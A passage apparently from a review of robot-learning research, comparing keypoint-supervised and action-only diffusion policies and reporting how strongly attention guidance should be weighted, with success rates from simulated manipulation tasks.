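The team tested the policy on three simulated tasks, with 90 attempts per condition:

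| Policy | Familiar conditions | New positions | New appearance | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion policy | 67.8% | 45.6% | 54.4% | 28.9% |
| Keypoint policy | 83.3% | 55.6% | 45.6% | 34.4% |
| Keypoint policy with correction | 84.4% | 70.0% | 76.7% | 67.8% |

When colourful patches covered the table, correcting the points raised success from 45.6% to 76.7%. The same trained policy ran in both cases, so the points must influence its movements. Adding noise to the points gradually lowered success, which also supports this. A more direct test would move a point onto the wrong object and check whether the robot followed the point.

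The measured benefit of supervision depends on which policy is used as the control. Removing keypoint supervision from the same network lowered success in familiar conditions from 83.3% to 52.2%, a drop of about 31 points. The ordinary diffusion policy, whose design is better suited to training on actions alone, reached 67.8% without keypoint labels. Measured against that policy, the benefit is 15.5 points, about half as large.

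Another experiment shows that a supervised map can display the right position even when that position alone doesn't control the robot. During normal training, Murooka and colleagues randomly replace some of the network's own vectors with ones computed from the labelled positions. A policy trained without this step succeeded 81.1% of the time on its own, but only 25.5% of the time when a user supplied correct points. Either the policy depended on something in its own vectors besides the two coordinates shown to the user, or the replacement vectors were too unfamiliar for it to use.

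A stricter version gives the action-generating part no visual information except the points' coordinates. It did as well as the default in familiar conditions and much better with the new appearance, at 70.0% without correction compared with 45.6%. In this version, the map reliably shows what visual information reaches the action-generating part, but not how the network chose the points.

### How much guidance to give

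Automatic labelling has weakened the usual argument for action-only training, which is that labels take too much work. With it, Jia and colleagues annotated 50 demonstrations in about 4 minutes, compared with 43.5 minutes by hand, and 92% of the demonstrations needed no correction. In some settings, action-only training can get close to the results of training with labels, as Seeker's crops did.

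A better argument is that people may label the wrong things. A policy might use a shadow to judge height, or the robot's arm to locate its hand, and training attention on an object mask would discourage both. Abolghasemi and colleagues noticed that their teacher's mask sometimes hid the robot arm, and partly for that reason they trained the policy's vector to retain information about the whole image. But a policy that is free to use unexpected cues may also use misleading ones, as in causal confusion.

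The experiments mostly favour weak guidance. In the gaze paper, $\lambda=0.001$ gave an average success rate of 90.8%, while $\lambda=0.01$ removed nearly all the benefit and $\lambda=10$ cut success to 41.6%. *GuidedVLA* also did better with a weight of 0.001 than with 0.01. On the three RoboTwin tasks, a mask that let attention fall anywhere on the object gave 83.3% success, while a target that concentrated attention at the object's centre gave 72.0%.

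Ge and colleagues found that training attention to match a label directly can be worse than not guiding it at all. They pretrained an image encoder on videos of people's hands, then tested it on four simulated robot tasks. Without attention guidance, success was 89.0%. Training attention to match a heatmap of the hand lowered it to 84.3%. Success was highest, at 92.2%, when they used the heatmap only to select one of the network's own attention maps, then trained the average of the heads in each early layer to match that map. Training every head to match the selected map gave only 86.3%, which they attribute to the heads becoming less diverse. The network's own map was a better target than the label, perhaps because it included objects near the hand as well as the hand.
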